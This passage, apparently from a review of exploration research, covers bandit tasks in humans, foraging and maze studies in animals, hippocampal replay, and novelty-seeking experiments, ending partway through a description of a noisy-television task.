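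Directed and random exploration are hard to tell apart in an ordinary bandit game. Players mostly pull the arm that has paid best, so the arm they know least about is usually also one that has paid badly. A player who goes back to that arm may want information or may have picked it by mistake, while one who avoids it may dislike uncertainty or just the low payoffs.

### The Horizon task

Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, avoided this problem by using the forced choices in the Horizon task, described earlier, to control what players know before they choose freely. The task's two slot machines have different average payoffs, and single payoffs vary around each average with a standard deviation of 8 points. In some games the player must pull each machine twice, and in others she must pull one machine once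 and the other three times. She can see from the start whether one free choice or six will follow.

Researchers usually analyse only the first free choice, because after that the player's own preferences again determine what she learns. They measure directed exploration in the unequal games, as described earlier. Neither machine offers more information in the equal games, so they use these to measure random exploration, which is how much more often players choose the machine with the lower average so far when they have six choices left than when they have one. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that using the one-choice games as a baseline controls for differences in how much people like uncertain options and how consistently they choose.

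Wilson and colleagues had Princeton students play 320 games each. With six choices left, the students picked the less familiar machine half the time even when its average was 8 points lower. Of the 30 students analysed, 25 had a larger information bonus in the long games than in the short ones, and 28 chose more randomly in the long games.

The reward-only account predicts a bonus that grows with the number of choices left, although the students' bonus was larger than optimal. The extra randomness is harder for the account to explain. When a player has pulled both machines twice, the one with the lower average looks worse and would give her no more information than the other, so an optimal player would not choose it at either horizon. Randomness might still help a player whose bonus is badly set, because she would sometimes try a machine she has undervalued.

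Neither of the standard rules reproduces these choices. A Thompson sampler with no prior expectations about the machines would pick the less familiar one only 19% of the time when that machine's average was 8 points lower, however many choices remained. UCB1's bonus doesn't depend on how many choices remain either. People do adjust to the number remaining, even though Witte and colleagues found that choosing the less familiar machine didn't raise earnings in their version of the task.

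### Giving up points to see a result

In most bandits, each pull brings both a payoff and information. Horvath, Colcombe and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation in an Information-Selective Symmetric Reversal Bandit Task*. On each of 160 trials, 24 people chose between a square and a triangle. One shape won a point 85% of the time and lost a point otherwise, while the other had the opposite odds. The shapes swapped odds every 17 to 23 trials. The player always received the points but saw the result only if she chose the shape on a particular side of the screen, and the shapes moved between sides.

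Participants chose the better shape 87% of the time when it was on the side that showed results, and 66% of the time when it was on the other side. They didn't know for certain which shape was better, so some of their choices of the worse shape were mistakes. But the difference of 21 percentage points shows that they also cared about seeing the result.

If a player is 60% sure that the square is better, choosing the triangle earns her 0.28 fewer points on average than choosing the square. The triangle can still be worth choosing, since what she learns may help her for many trials. Horvath and colleagues found the most support for a model in which the player adds expected reward to a bonus for how much she expects her beliefs to change. The comparison shows that both reward and information guided participants' choices, but not whether they gave up the right amount of reward for information.

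### Relative and total uncertainty

The psychologist Samuel Gershman tested people's rules differently, by varying how uncertain each option was. He set out the approach in 2018 and developed a task for it in a 2019 paper. In *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, Gershman and Tzovaras repeated the experiment with 116 people.

Each person played 30 two-armed bandits, with ten pulls per bandit. Each arm was labelled either safe, meaning it paid the same amount on every pull, or risky, meaning its payoffs varied around a fixed average. The averages came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. One pull of a safe arm therefore reveals exactly what it pays, but after one pull of a risky arm, a Bayesian player is still uncertain about its average, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

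Optimism and Thompson sampling respond differently to this uncertainty. An optimistic player adds an uncertainty bonus to each arm, so its choices depend on relative uncertainty, the difference in uncertainty between the two arms. A Thompson sampler draws a value for each arm and compares them. The difference between the draws has a standard deviation equal to the total uncertainty, the square root of the sum of the two variances. More total uncertainty makes the sampler's choices more random, whichever arm the uncertainty comes from.

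Suppose the player has pulled each arm once and estimates that arm 1 is 3 points better. The optimistic rule in this table adds one standard deviation to each estimate:

| Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Total uncertainty | Chance that a Thompson sampler pulls arm 1 | Optimistic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | 100% | Arm 1 |
| Risky | Safe | 3.7 | 79% | Arm 1 |
| Safe | Risky | 3.7 | 79% | Arm 2 |
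| Risky | Risky | 5.3 | 72% | Arm 1 |

Swapping the labels in the two middle rows changes the optimistic choice but leaves the Thompson sampler's probabilities unchanged. Gershman's choice equation allows for both kinds of influence:

P(arm 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂V/TU + w₃RU).

Here V is arm 1's estimate minus arm 2's, TU is total uncertainty, and RU is relative uncertainty, which is arm 1's uncertainty minus arm 2's. Φ converts the sum into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and large positive numbers approaching 100%. In pure Thompson sampling, w₂ is 1 and the other weights are 0. In optimism with some noise, w₁ and w₃ are positive and w₂ is 0.

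Gershman and Tzovaras found that w₂ and w₃ were both clearly positive. In the two mixed conditions, people preferred whichever arm was risky. People also responded less sharply to differences in estimated payoff when both arms were risky than when both were safe. Both results matched Gershman's earlier ones.

They also compared how well different versions of the equation explained the choices, using a measure of fit on which higher is better:

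| Terms in the equation | Fit (pseudo-R²) |
|---|---|
| V/TU (Thompson sampling) | 0.075 |
| V | 0.245 |
| V and RU | 0.317 |
| V, RU and V/TU | 0.332 |

The full equation fitted best even after a penalty for its extra terms. But Thompson sampling alone did much worse than the difference in estimates alone, and total uncertainty added little beyond the other terms. So people are not simply Thompson samplers, although uncertainty does affect how randomly they choose. Fan, Gershman and Phelps reached a similar conclusion in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, which reported two studies with 985 people in total. They described a mixture of three strategies, sensitive to relative uncertainty, total uncertainty and the difference in value.

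People could have a positive w₃ because they enjoy uncertainty or because they explore uncertain arms to earn more points. The equation can't distinguish these motives because it gives relative uncertainty the same weight on all ten pulls, whereas a reward maximiser's bonus would fall to zero on the last one. Evidence that people seek useful information therefore has to come from tasks that vary the horizon.

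The test also depends on having only two arms, as *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* points out. Suppose two arms have estimates of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a third has an estimate of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 10. A Thompson sampler pulls the third arm about 47% of the time and each of the others about 26%. This looks like directed exploration, because the sampler favours the uncertain arm despite its lower estimate.

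Simpler habits may also contribute to exploration. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* describes two that a player can add to either rule. She can give a fixed bonus to any option she has never tried, or occasionally choose without regard to value. Neither habit requires her to keep track of uncertainty.

### Changing one kind of exploration without the other

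Directed and random exploration seem to be separate tendencies, since one can change without the other. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* tested this with the Horizon task and transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic pulses to alter activity in a small part of the brain. Stimulating the right frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, affected directed exploration but not random exploration.

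This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters chose when to stimulate. But it shows only that directed exploration depends on something random exploration doesn't, not that this part of the brain computes an information bonus. A player also has to notice which machine is less familiar and work out whether there is time to use the information, and the stimulation might have disrupted either of these steps.

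Correlational studies also separate directed from random exploration. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* links the two strategies to different patterns of brain activity. According to *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, how steeply people discount delayed rewards is related only to directed exploration. This partly fits the theory, because a reward maximiser's information bonus depends on how much she values later rewards.

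Gershman and Tzovaras studied genetic differences related to dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. People with one variant of a gene called COMT responded more strongly to relative uncertainty, but their response to total uncertainty was no different. A variant of a second gene, DARPP-32, was associated with a stronger response to total uncertainty. Its apparent effect on directed exploration disappeared when they analysed the data with the choice equation. These links are less convincing than the stimulation result because the smaller COMT group had only 27 people.

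### Looking one pull ahead in a world that might change

The choice equation describes what influences people, but not how they might work out what information is worth. One possibility is the knowledge gradient, a rule that treats the next pull as the last chance to learn. The player gives each arm the score

expected immediate reward + (pulls left after this one) × (expected rise in the best estimate).

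In the earlier two-pull example, the safe arm paid 0.55 and the expected rise from one pull of the untried arm was 0.058. She tries the untried arm when two pulls are left, because it scores 0.558, but takes the safe arm when only one is left, because the untried arm then scores 0.5.

In this example, the rule matches optimal play with up to two pulls left and comes close with a few more. With three pulls left, someone who follows the rule is indifferent between the untried arm and a safe payment of 0.583, while the optimal player is indifferent at 0.591. With four pulls left, the figures are 0.600 and 0.616. But the rule's indifference point can never reach 2/3, because a single success can't raise the untried arm's estimate above that. Someone who follows the rule would therefore never try the other arm if the safe arm paid 0.7, even with 1,000 pulls left.

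In *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* (2013), Zhang and Yu tested this rule on the choices people had made in Steyvers and colleagues' four-armed games. They combined it with two assumptions about learning. In one version, the player believes that success rates stay fixed. In the other, she believes that before each pull, every arm has some chance of getting a new success rate from the prior. This second player is a "forgetful" Bayesian because she gives older results less weight.

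The forgetful learner with the knowledge gradient predicted people's individual choices better than the optimal policy, a rule that explores at random on a fixed share of pulls, or a rule that stays after a success and switches after a failure. The stay-or-switch rule had done well in Steyvers and colleagues' own analysis, but a forgetful learner can make much the same choices as someone who uses that rule.

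The comparison was slightly unfair to the optimal policy. To save computation, Zhang and Yu gave the forgetful version of that policy the rate of change they had estimated for the knowledge gradient, which may not have been its best setting. It also seems odd that people would behave as if the arms could change, since the experimenters had told them that the rates were drawn only once, and their earlier results all stayed on the screen. Perhaps they didn't believe the instructions, or perhaps giving more weight to recent results is a habit that usually works well outside the laboratory.

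The size of the information bonus that researchers infer depends on what they assume about this belief. Suppose a player estimates one arm at 0.50 and another at 0.29, then leaves the second alone for five pulls. If she thinks rates are fixed, her estimate stays at 0.29, and going back lowers her expected reward by 0.21. If she thinks each rate has a 20% chance of being replaced before every pull by a new one that averages 0.50, her estimate rises to 0.43, and going back lowers her expected reward by only 0.07. A researcher who wrongly assumes she thinks rates are fixed will attribute the 0.14 difference to a bonus or to noise. The opposite error is also possible, because a belief in change also makes a neglected arm more informative to try.

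The knowledge gradient's bonus grows with the number of pulls left, as people's did in the Horizon task, but it doesn't match the size of theirs. With six pulls left and no prior expectations, the rule would accept a machine about 3.9 points behind, roughly half the gap that Wilson and colleagues observed. The experiments therefore support a limited version of the reward-only account. People respond to uncertainty and the remaining time in the direction that reward maximisation predicts, but they seem to use rules simpler than the optimal policy, and these rules can produce the wrong amount of exploration.

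### Avoiding the greater unknown

In *Human Exploration Strategically Balances Approaching and Avoiding Uncertainty*, Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy found that people sometimes lean towards the option they know more about, which they should never do if they simply add a bonus for uncertainty. The 194 participants explored four tables, each with two decks of cards in two colours, such as orange and blue. On each trial, they chose between two of the tables and turned over a card at the one they chose. Exploring earned no money. After a random number of trials, participants took a test in which they had to pick the deck with more of a given colour at each table, for 25 cents per correct answer.

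There were no immediate rewards to collect, so a participant who wanted money had to learn as much as possible about the right things. Abir and colleagues compared three rules for choosing a table: how much participants could expect to learn from the next card, how uncertain they currently were about which deck had more of the colour, and how few cards they had seen there. Current uncertainty predicted choices best. Participants tended to return to tables where they had already seen more cards, the opposite of the third rule.

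The preference for uncertainty reversed when participants knew very little about either table. Abir and colleagues measured each table's uncertainty as entropy, in units called nats, and added the two values. Participants tended to choose the more uncertain table when the total was below 1.28 nats and the less uncertain one when it was above. The highest possible total is 1.39 nats, for someone who has no idea which deck is which at either table, so the preference reversed only near complete ignorance.

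Suppose a participant has turned over one card at one table and none at the other, and initially considers every mixture of colours equally likely. She is two-thirds sure of the next card's colour at the first table and has no idea at the second, so her total uncertainty is 1.33 nats. People in this range tended to return to the table they had started on.

Abir and colleagues expected difficult choices to make people avoid uncertainty, because memory and attention are limited. Learning about one table before starting on the next leaves less to keep in mind. Participants also decided more quickly when they avoided the more uncertain table. Those who avoided it more strongly did no worse on the test, though those with a stronger general tendency to approach uncertainty did better. People with good memories might do well whatever order they explore in, so these comparisons don't prove that avoidance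 is harmless. But they suggest that gathering information more slowly can still be sensible for someone who has to remember it.

### Choices that only look random

The evidence for random exploration has a further weakness. Researchers usually infer randomness from choices that their model of learning fails to predict, so a person who learns imprecisely can appear to choose at random. Suppose one arm has averaged 60 points and another 55, but a player estimates the averages as 56 and 58. If she picks the second arm because she thinks it is better, she is trying to exploit, but researchers using the model would count her choice as exploration.

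In 2019 Findling and colleagues attributed much apparently random exploration to noise in learning. Unlike a slip of the finger, which affects only one choice, noise in learning produces a mistaken estimate that affects every choice until new results correct it.

*Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* uses separate settings for noise in learning and noise in choice. It simulates players with and without each kind of noise to measure how much each reduces their rewards. When unexpected uncertainty, which comes from changes in the options themselves, was higher, people chose more variably but learned more precisely. If all the variability came from general carelessness, both kinds of noise should have risen together. Some of the variability therefore appears to be a response to the situation, even if much of the rest is error.

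The Horizon task also suggests that not all of the noise is fixed. Players had to average the same four results whether they had one choice left or six, so a constant level of imprecision can't explain why their choices varied more in the long games. But they might have averaged less carefully when they knew they would have five more chances, which would raise the measure of random exploration even if they didn't intend to explore. *Expecting the unexpected*, a review of how learning under uncertainty develops with age, also warns that exploration and noise in decisions can be hard to distinguish.

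Some of the unexplained choices may not be random. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026) distinguishes real randomness from variability caused by something the model leaves out. For instance, a player who gives extra weight to the last payoff will often depart predictably from a model that weights all payoffs equally. One way to tell the difference is to give her the same sequence of results twice. If she is following a rule the model leaves out, she should make the same choice both times, whereas random noise will sometimes change her choice.

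## Exploration in animals: foraging, novel objects and mazes

An animal has to learn from experience how a bandit game works and how many pulls are left, whereas a person can be told. This makes the animal's beliefs about the task even harder to establish. But foraging animals constantly face choices like those in a bandit problem, and researchers have long tested whether the animals sample as a reward maximiser would.

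### Great tits at two feeding places

In *Test of optimal sampling by foraging great tits* (1978), Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor let great tits choose between two feeding places with different chances of giving food. To get as much food as possible, a bird should try both for a while and then settle on the one that seems better.

The best time to stop sampling depends partly on how different the two places turn out to be. Suppose a bird starts with uniform priors and has visited each place ten times. If one place has given food eight times and the other twice, the probability that the second is really better is about 0.4%. If the counts are six and four, the probability is about 20%, so further sampling is much more likely to change the bird's choice. A bird should also sample longer if it has more visits left.

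Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) report in *Decision-making without a brain* that, in earlier studies, great tits, pigeons and sticklebacks all learned to use only the better option and came close to the predicted optimum.

But a bird can come close to the optimum without calculating it. Suppose it alternates between the two places until one has given three more rewards than the other, and then stays there. If the places give food on 40% and 10% of visits, the bird stops alternating after about 10 visits to each and picks the better place more than 99% of the time. If the chances are 30% and 20%, it takes about 20 visits to each and picks the better place 83% of the time. This bird samples for longer when the places are similar, as an optimal bird would, but it only has to keep track of which place is ahead and by how much. An experimenter could tell the two birds apart by changing the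 length of the session, which should affect only the optimal bird's sampling.

Reid and colleagues point out that the earlier studies compared animals only with models of optimal choice. A close fit to such a model can't exclude a simpler rule that nobody tested.

The amount that bumblebees sample also changes in the predicted direction. In Keasar and colleagues' *Bees in two-armed bandit situations* (2002), each bee made 300 visits to blue and yellow artificial flowers that gave sugar solution with different probabilities. The bees sampled the poorer colour less when the difference in payoff was larger, but they didn't choose the better colour exclusively. Continued sampling makes sense if the flowers' payoffs can change, although occasional mistakes would produce the same pattern.

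### A bandit player without a brain

Reid and colleagues gave a similar problem to the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell with no neurons. They placed the cell between two strips of agar, each 31 mm long and divided into 1 mm sites, some of which contained oats. In one version, one strip had 4 sites with food and the other had 8. The cell could spread along both strips at once, and they recorded which end it reached first.

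The cell kept exploring both strips when they were equally good. When one was richer, it typically explored about seven sites on each strip if the food was evenly spaced, or about eleven if the food was placed randomly, and then continued along the richer strip. In every version with unequal strips, cells reached the end of the richer one first more often than they would by chance.

Reid and colleagues then compared ten possible rules, including Thompson sampling and the Gittins index, with the cells' movements. The best fit came from a much simpler rule. If the cell has found R food sites on the right and L on the left, its chance of moving right next is

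(R + 1) / (R + L + 2).

Suppose the cell has found food at three of three sites on the right and three of nine on the left. The rule gives each side a 50% chance, because it ignores the sites without food. An agent following the Gittins index would go right. The rule also has no information bonus. A cell that follows it tends to favour the strip it has explored more, because it has had more opportunities to find food there.

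In simulations, this rule still performed well compared with the best achievable result. The cell could follow it without any central calculation, because the parts that touch food pulse faster and draw more of the cell's contents towards them. Each time the cell finds food in one direction, it becomes more likely to move further that way.

The slime mould therefore samples two options and then exploits the better one, much as the great tits do, though it probably doesn't represent the value of information. Such a pattern can show that an organism forages effectively, but not whether it explores to get food later, enjoys exploring or has any motive.

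### Mice and an unfamiliar object

An unfamiliar thing may be dangerous as well as rewarding. Akiti and colleagues (2022) placed a new object in an arena that mice already knew. The object neither rewarded nor harmed them. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) models how 26 of the mice explored it.

All the mice began cautiously, keeping their noses closer to the object than their tails. Shen and Dayan sorted them by what they did next:

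| Group | Mice | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | Switched to confident visits, in which the tail was sometimes closer than the nose, and later spent less time near the object |
| Intermediate | 5 | Switched to confident visits and did not cut back |
| Timid | 9 | Never switched, but continued to make cautious visits |

The model is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). The simulated mouse can stay in a "nest", which stands for everywhere away from the object, or approach the object cautiously or confidently. A visit lasts two to four steps. The mouse believes that a predator might detect it during the visit and that it is more likely to escape if it approached cautiously, but no predator ever appears.

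The believed chance of detection on step τ of a visit is

h_τ = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃) … (1 − θ_τ).

Each θ is an unknown probability between 0 and 1 that adds to the danger as the visit goes on. The mouse has a Beta prior over each one and updates it after every safe visit. For example, suppose that θ₂ and θ₃ both have a prior average of 25%, and the mouse makes ten safe visits of two steps each. How much it learns from them depends on how firmly it held its original belief about θ₂:

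| | Weak prior for θ₂, Beta(1,3) | Firm prior for θ₂, Beta(10,30) |
|---|---|---|
| Danger on step 2, before the visits | 25% | 25% |
| Danger on step 2, after the visits | 7% | 20% |
| Danger on step 3, before the visits | 44% | 44% |
| Danger on step 3, after the visits | 30% | 40% |

The simulated mouse makes short, repeated visits because it expects the danger to grow at each step and reset when the mouse returns to the nest. When short visits prove safe, longer ones also seem less dangerous, so a mouse with flexible beliefs gradually stays longer.

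#### The reward for approaching

Shen and Dayan also gave the mouse in their model a reason to approach at all by adding an exploration bonus, which comes from a limited pool. At each step near the object, the mouse takes a fraction of what remains in the pool. It collects the bonus slightly faster on confident visits than on cautious ones. The pool refills slowly, as if the mouse were forgetting what it had learned or thought the object might have changed.

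Suppose the pool starts at 10 and regains 0.1 per step. Three steps of a confident visit reduce it to about 7.3, and the mouse then needs 27 steps in the nest to refill it. After many visits the pool stays low, so the mouse waits longer before it returns. In the model, this is why brave mice eventually visited less often.

Shen and Dayan call this motivation purely intrinsic because the object offered no real reward, but they also intend the bonus to approximate the value of learning whether the object could be useful. A fully Bayesian model would derive that value from the mouse's beliefs about possible rewards, but would require far more computation. Their model does derive the value of learning about the danger. However, that knowledge is useful only if the mouse has something to gain near the object, and most of the gain it expects comes from the added bonus.

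The model's success therefore can't show that mice explore only for extrinsic reward. It can't show that they enjoy novelty either, because the same bonus could stand for expected food.

#### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

An ordinary reward-maximising agent maximises its average reward over all possible outcomes. The simulated mouse can instead maximise conditional value at risk, which is the average over only the worst fraction α of outcomes, where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the mouse counts every outcome, and smaller values make it more averse to risk. The model applies this weighting at each step of the mouse's planning.

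Suppose a single visit has a 90% chance of a gain of 1 and a 10% chance of a loss of 5. The ordinary average is 0.4, so a risk-neutral mouse should go. At α = 0.5, only the worst half of the outcomes count. That half contains the full 10% chance of the loss and a 40% chance of the gain, so the average is

(0.1 × (−5) + 0.4 × 1) / 0.5 = −0.2,

and the mouse should stay away.

A risk-neutral mouse that thought the chance of the loss was 20% would also value the visit at −0.2. It would make the same choice, but out of pessimism about the danger rather than aversion to risk. When Shen and Dayan fitted the model, they could likewise explain a timid mouse's behaviour with either more risk aversion and a lower expected danger, or less risk aversion and a higher expected danger. They could fit the full range of behaviour with α fixed at 1 by letting beliefs about the danger vary, but not by varying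 α alone, because mice also differed in how long they were willing to stay.

This matters for the reward-only account, because a mouse with α below 1 does not maximise expected reward. The results don't show whether any of the mice failed to maximise it for this reason. Shen and Dayan suggest that this could be tested after learning. Experience can correct a pessimistic belief, but a risk-averse mouse will still give extra weight to bad outcomes once it knows the true odds.

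#### Why some mice kept avoiding a harmless object

In the model, timid mice firmly believe that longer visits are dangerous. They make only short visits, which teach them little, and they use up most of the bonus before learning that the object is safe. They then have too little reason to stay longer, so they don't collect the evidence that would correct their beliefs. Similarly, a bandit player who abandons a good arm after a few bad results doesn't collect the evidence that would show the arm is good.

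Even timid mice return, because the bonus slowly refills. The model also predicts that all the mice would eventually become confident, since each visit provides a little more evidence of safety, but the experiment was too short to test this.

Familiarity with the object should reduce the expected danger and the desire to investigate. Shen and Dayan also modelled nine mice that already knew the object but met it in a new setting. Eight behaved like brave mice. These eight had lower fitted values for expected danger and the exploration bonus than the brave mice that had never seen the object.

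Shen and Dayan fitted the model's nine parameters for each mouse to only four or five summary measures of that mouse's behaviour, so the model could fit well even if some of its parts are wrong. In the model, visits can only get longer, but a few mice made shorter ones later on. Akiti and colleagues had explained the same experiment with a simpler model, in which mice learn how threatening the object is without planning ahead.

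### A night in a labyrinth

A large maze takes an animal longer to explore than a new object does. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, connected each mouse's cage to a dark maze and left the mouse undisturbed for seven hours. Each route from the entrance passed through six forks before reaching one of 64 dead ends. Ten thirsty mice could get a drop of water at one dead end, at most once every 90 seconds. Nine other mice had food and water in their cages and found no reward in the maze.

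All the thirsty mice found the water within 34 minutes. After about ten drinks they could usually reach it efficiently, and late in the night about three-quarters of their trips from the entrance had no wrong turns. Yet they still spent most of their time in the maze on something else:

| | Thirsty mice, with water in the maze | Mice with no reward in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the night spent in the maze | 47% | 44% |
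| Share of maze time spent exploring | 84% | 95% |

Over the night, the thirsty mice's share of exploration fell only from 92% to 75%. After a drink, they went on to explore about 90% of the time.

These percentages depend on a broad definition of exploration. Rosenberg and colleagues counted all time in the maze unless the mouse was drinking or on a direct path to the water or the exit, so their total includes pauses for grooming and the occasional nap. But the mice also covered the maze systematically. On average, they needed about 83 visits to dead ends to see half of them. An animal that chose its turns at random would need about 139, and one with a perfect memory and plan would need 32.

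The mice may have explored because it could help them later. A thirsty mouse knew of one water source, which refilled slowly, and couldn't rule out that there was another. When the researchers later installed three water ports, mice quickly found them all. A thirsty mouse also missed little water by exploring, since it couldn't get another drop for 90 seconds anyway. Even the mice with plenty of water might have been learning a layout that could be useful if they needed food or a way to escape.

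Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the mice also found exploring rewarding in itself. The mice without a reward in the maze had everything they needed at home, yet they spent nearly half the night in the maze. They also had almost the same turning habits as the thirsty mice. Both groups tended to keep going forward and to alternate left and right turns. A simulated animal with only these habits and a mild preference for side branches explored about 87% as efficiently as the mice. Mice can therefore search well without working out what they might learn from each turn, and perhaps without any particular goal.

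The mice were most likely to re-enter the maze immediately after returning to the cage. Their rate of entry fell by a factor of four over the first minute in the cage and then stayed steady. If the urge to explore worked like hunger, it would have been weakest just after a long trip.

This pattern is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the mice were checking for changes. Suppose each of the 64 dead ends has a 1% chance per hour of gaining some food. One minute after a complete survey, the chance that any of them has new food is about 1%, but after an hour it is 47%. A mouse that had just finished checking should therefore wait before checking again. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that on these very short visits home, the mice may only have been making sure that the way back was still open. In that case they had not finished exploring, and the quick return isn't evidence against either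 explanation.

Neither group of mice had to give up much food or water to explore, so the experiment can't show whether they valued exploration beyond the rewards it might later bring. The next section discusses a more direct test, in which animals give up food for advance information they can't use.

### Planning through future beliefs during rest

If animals explore for future reward, they need some way to estimate what information is worth. Exact planning in a BAMDP takes far too much computation for an animal to do while it pauses at a junction. Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, propose that animals do some of the computation while they rest.

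Their proposal builds on hippocampal replay. The hippocampus is a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, and some of its neurons, called place cells, are active when an animal is in a particular location. When the animal rests, these cells often fire in sequences that correspond to paths through its surroundings, but much faster than the animal would travel them.

In an earlier theory, Mattar and Daw treated each replayed step as an update to the estimated value of an action. Under this theory, the brain should prioritise the update with the highest product of gain and need. Gain is how much the update would improve the animal's choices at that point, and need is how often the animal expects to be there. But the theory assumed that the animal already knew its environment, so replay could improve only its use of existing knowledge.

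Antonov and Dayan replaced locations with pairs of a location and a belief, like the hyperstates of a BAMDP. In their example, an agent that updates values as though its beliefs will never change prefers an arm known to give a reward 51% of the time to an uncertain one that gives a reward 50% of the time on average. When its updates include what it might learn, it can prefer the uncertain arm, as in the two-pull example.

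They then simulated an agent in a maze with a blocked shortcut. When the agent planned without considering uncertainty, it kept taking the long route after the barrier was removed and did not find the shortcut in 2,000 moves. If it instead allowed for the possibility that the barrier was open, its replay started at the barrier and ran backwards towards the agent's location, raising the value of each step along the way, and the agent went to check the barrier.

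If the barrier turned out to be closed, the agent had to undo those changes. Updating one step at a time often failed, because the agent corrected the value next to the barrier but left the neighbouring values inflated, so it went back. Evaluating and updating a whole sequence together solved this. The simulated agent also needed some randomness in its planned choices. Without it, the agent would expect never to visit an unexplored place, so the need there would be zero and replay would never include it.

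The main evidence comes from an earlier experiment by Ólafsdóttir and colleagues. Rats ran along the stem of a T-shaped maze while a transparent barrier kept them out of the two side arms. The researchers then placed a visible reward in one arm. When the rats next rested, their place cells replayed paths through that arm more often than chance, although the rats had never entered it. The cells did not do this for the other arm. Antonov and Dayan reproduced this pattern with an agent that was unsure whether it could cross the barrier.

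The result fits Antonov and Dayan's theory but doesn't test its central claim. A rat might replay the same path simply because it expected to reach the visible food, even if it wasn't planning to find out about the barrier. They acknowledge that there is little experimental evidence on how uncertainty affects replay, and that finding the best update would take a great deal of computation. Their theory predicts that replay changes with the animal's uncertainty, which researchers could test by keeping the visible reward the same and varying how often the barrier opens.

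## Seeking novelty and information that do not pay

The mice that spent half the night in an empty maze gave up very little to be there. A harder test for the reward-only account is whether people or animals will give up money, food or time for something that cannot improve any later choice. Researchers have tested this with options that are new only in appearance, and with early information about a reward that the subject cannot change.

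### Unfamiliar pictures

An option that looks new usually also has an unknown payoff, which makes it hard to tell whether people like novelty or want information. Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008) separated the two in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*. They showed 15 people 32 landscape photographs, eight times each, without rewards. The participants then played a four-armed bandit in which each arm was a photograph that paid £1 or nothing. Some of the photographs were familiar and some were new, but players knew nothing about any photograph's payoff when it first appeared in the game.

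A reward maximiser should value new and familiar photographs equally. The model that best fitted the players' choices gave new photographs a starting value of 41 pence and familiar ones 37. A typical player would therefore choose a new photograph over a familiar one even if she expected the familiar one to pay 3 pence more. But the bonus for novelty varied widely between players, from −17% to 53% of a familiar photograph's value, so some preferred the familiar ones.

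Wittmann and colleagues suggest that people use novelty as a quick substitute for uncertainty. This works well if unfamiliar things usually have unknown payoffs, but it fails when, for example, a manufacturer sells an old product in new packaging.

People may also favour new options because similar ones have been rewarding. In *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Gershman and Niv (2015) propose that people infer the value of an untried option from their experience with similar ones. A diner who has liked nearly every restaurant she has tried in a town has good reason to expect the next one to be good, but if most were bad, she should expect another bad one. Their two experiments supported the idea that people learn such patterns and apply them to new options. So when someone picks a new option over one known to give good rewards, an experimenter has to consider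 what that person expected from it. This explanation fits Wittmann and colleagues' result less well, because the new and familiar photographs had the same range of rewards, though some players may have had better luck with the new ones.

### Novelty as a way to find a goal

Seeking novelty can be a good way to search, even for someone who only wants to reach a goal. In *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021), 12 people searched for a goal picture, moving between pictures by clicking on one of four disks. Seven pictures formed a path to the goal. At each, one disk led a step forward, two led to a trap and one did nothing. Someone clicking at random would need about 10,000 clicks to reach the goal. The participants needed 118 on average the first time, although they had no sign of whether they were getting closer.

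Participants fell into the traps often, so the trap pictures soon became familiar, while the pictures near the goal stayed rare. Anyone who headed for rarely seen pictures therefore moved towards the goal without knowing where it was. Xu and colleagues found that novelty seeking explained the participants' choices better than surprise seeking or uncertainty seeking. But in this task, people would have gone the same way whether they valued novelty for its own sake or used it only to find the goal.

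### The noisy-television problem

An experimenter can tell these two people apart by adding a source of novelty that never leads to reward, like the randomly switching television described earlier. Such a source can distract artificial agents, and their designers call this the noisy-television problem.

Some intrinsic rewards cause this problem and others don't. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, compared three:

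| Intrinsic reward | Definition | When it is high |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −ln(share of past steps spent in this state) | The agent has rarely been in this state |
| Surprise | −ln(probability of this state, given the last state and action) | The agent did not expect its action to lead here |
| Information gain | Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's old and new beliefs | The result changes the agent's beliefs about where actions lead |

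Suppose a button brings up one of 50 pictures at random, and an agent estimates their probabilities by counting how often each appears, starting each count at one. On the first press, its surprise is ln 50, or 3.9. After 1,000 presses, with each picture seen 20 times, the agent knows the odds very well but still can't predict the next picture, so its surprise remains 3.9. Its information gain per press has fallen from about 0.006 to 0.00002. An agent that seeks surprise will therefore keep pressing, while one that seeks information gain will lose interest.

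An agent that seeks novelty also stays attracted to the pictures, because there are so many that each one remains rare. If the agent spends half its time on the 50 random pictures and half in eight other places, each picture gets 1% of its time and has a novelty of 4.6, while each of the other places gets 6.25% and has a novelty of 2.8. The pictures would lose this advantage only if the agent spent 86% of its time on them.

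### People searching where there is nothing to find

Modirshanechi and colleagues built a noisy television into a task for people. Participants saw each of the task's 61 states as a picture and moved between them by clicking one of three disks. Six pictures formed a path to a goal, and two were traps that led back to the start of the path. Another 50 made up the random part. At the fourth picture on the path, one disk led to a random picture from these 50. From there, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to another random picture.

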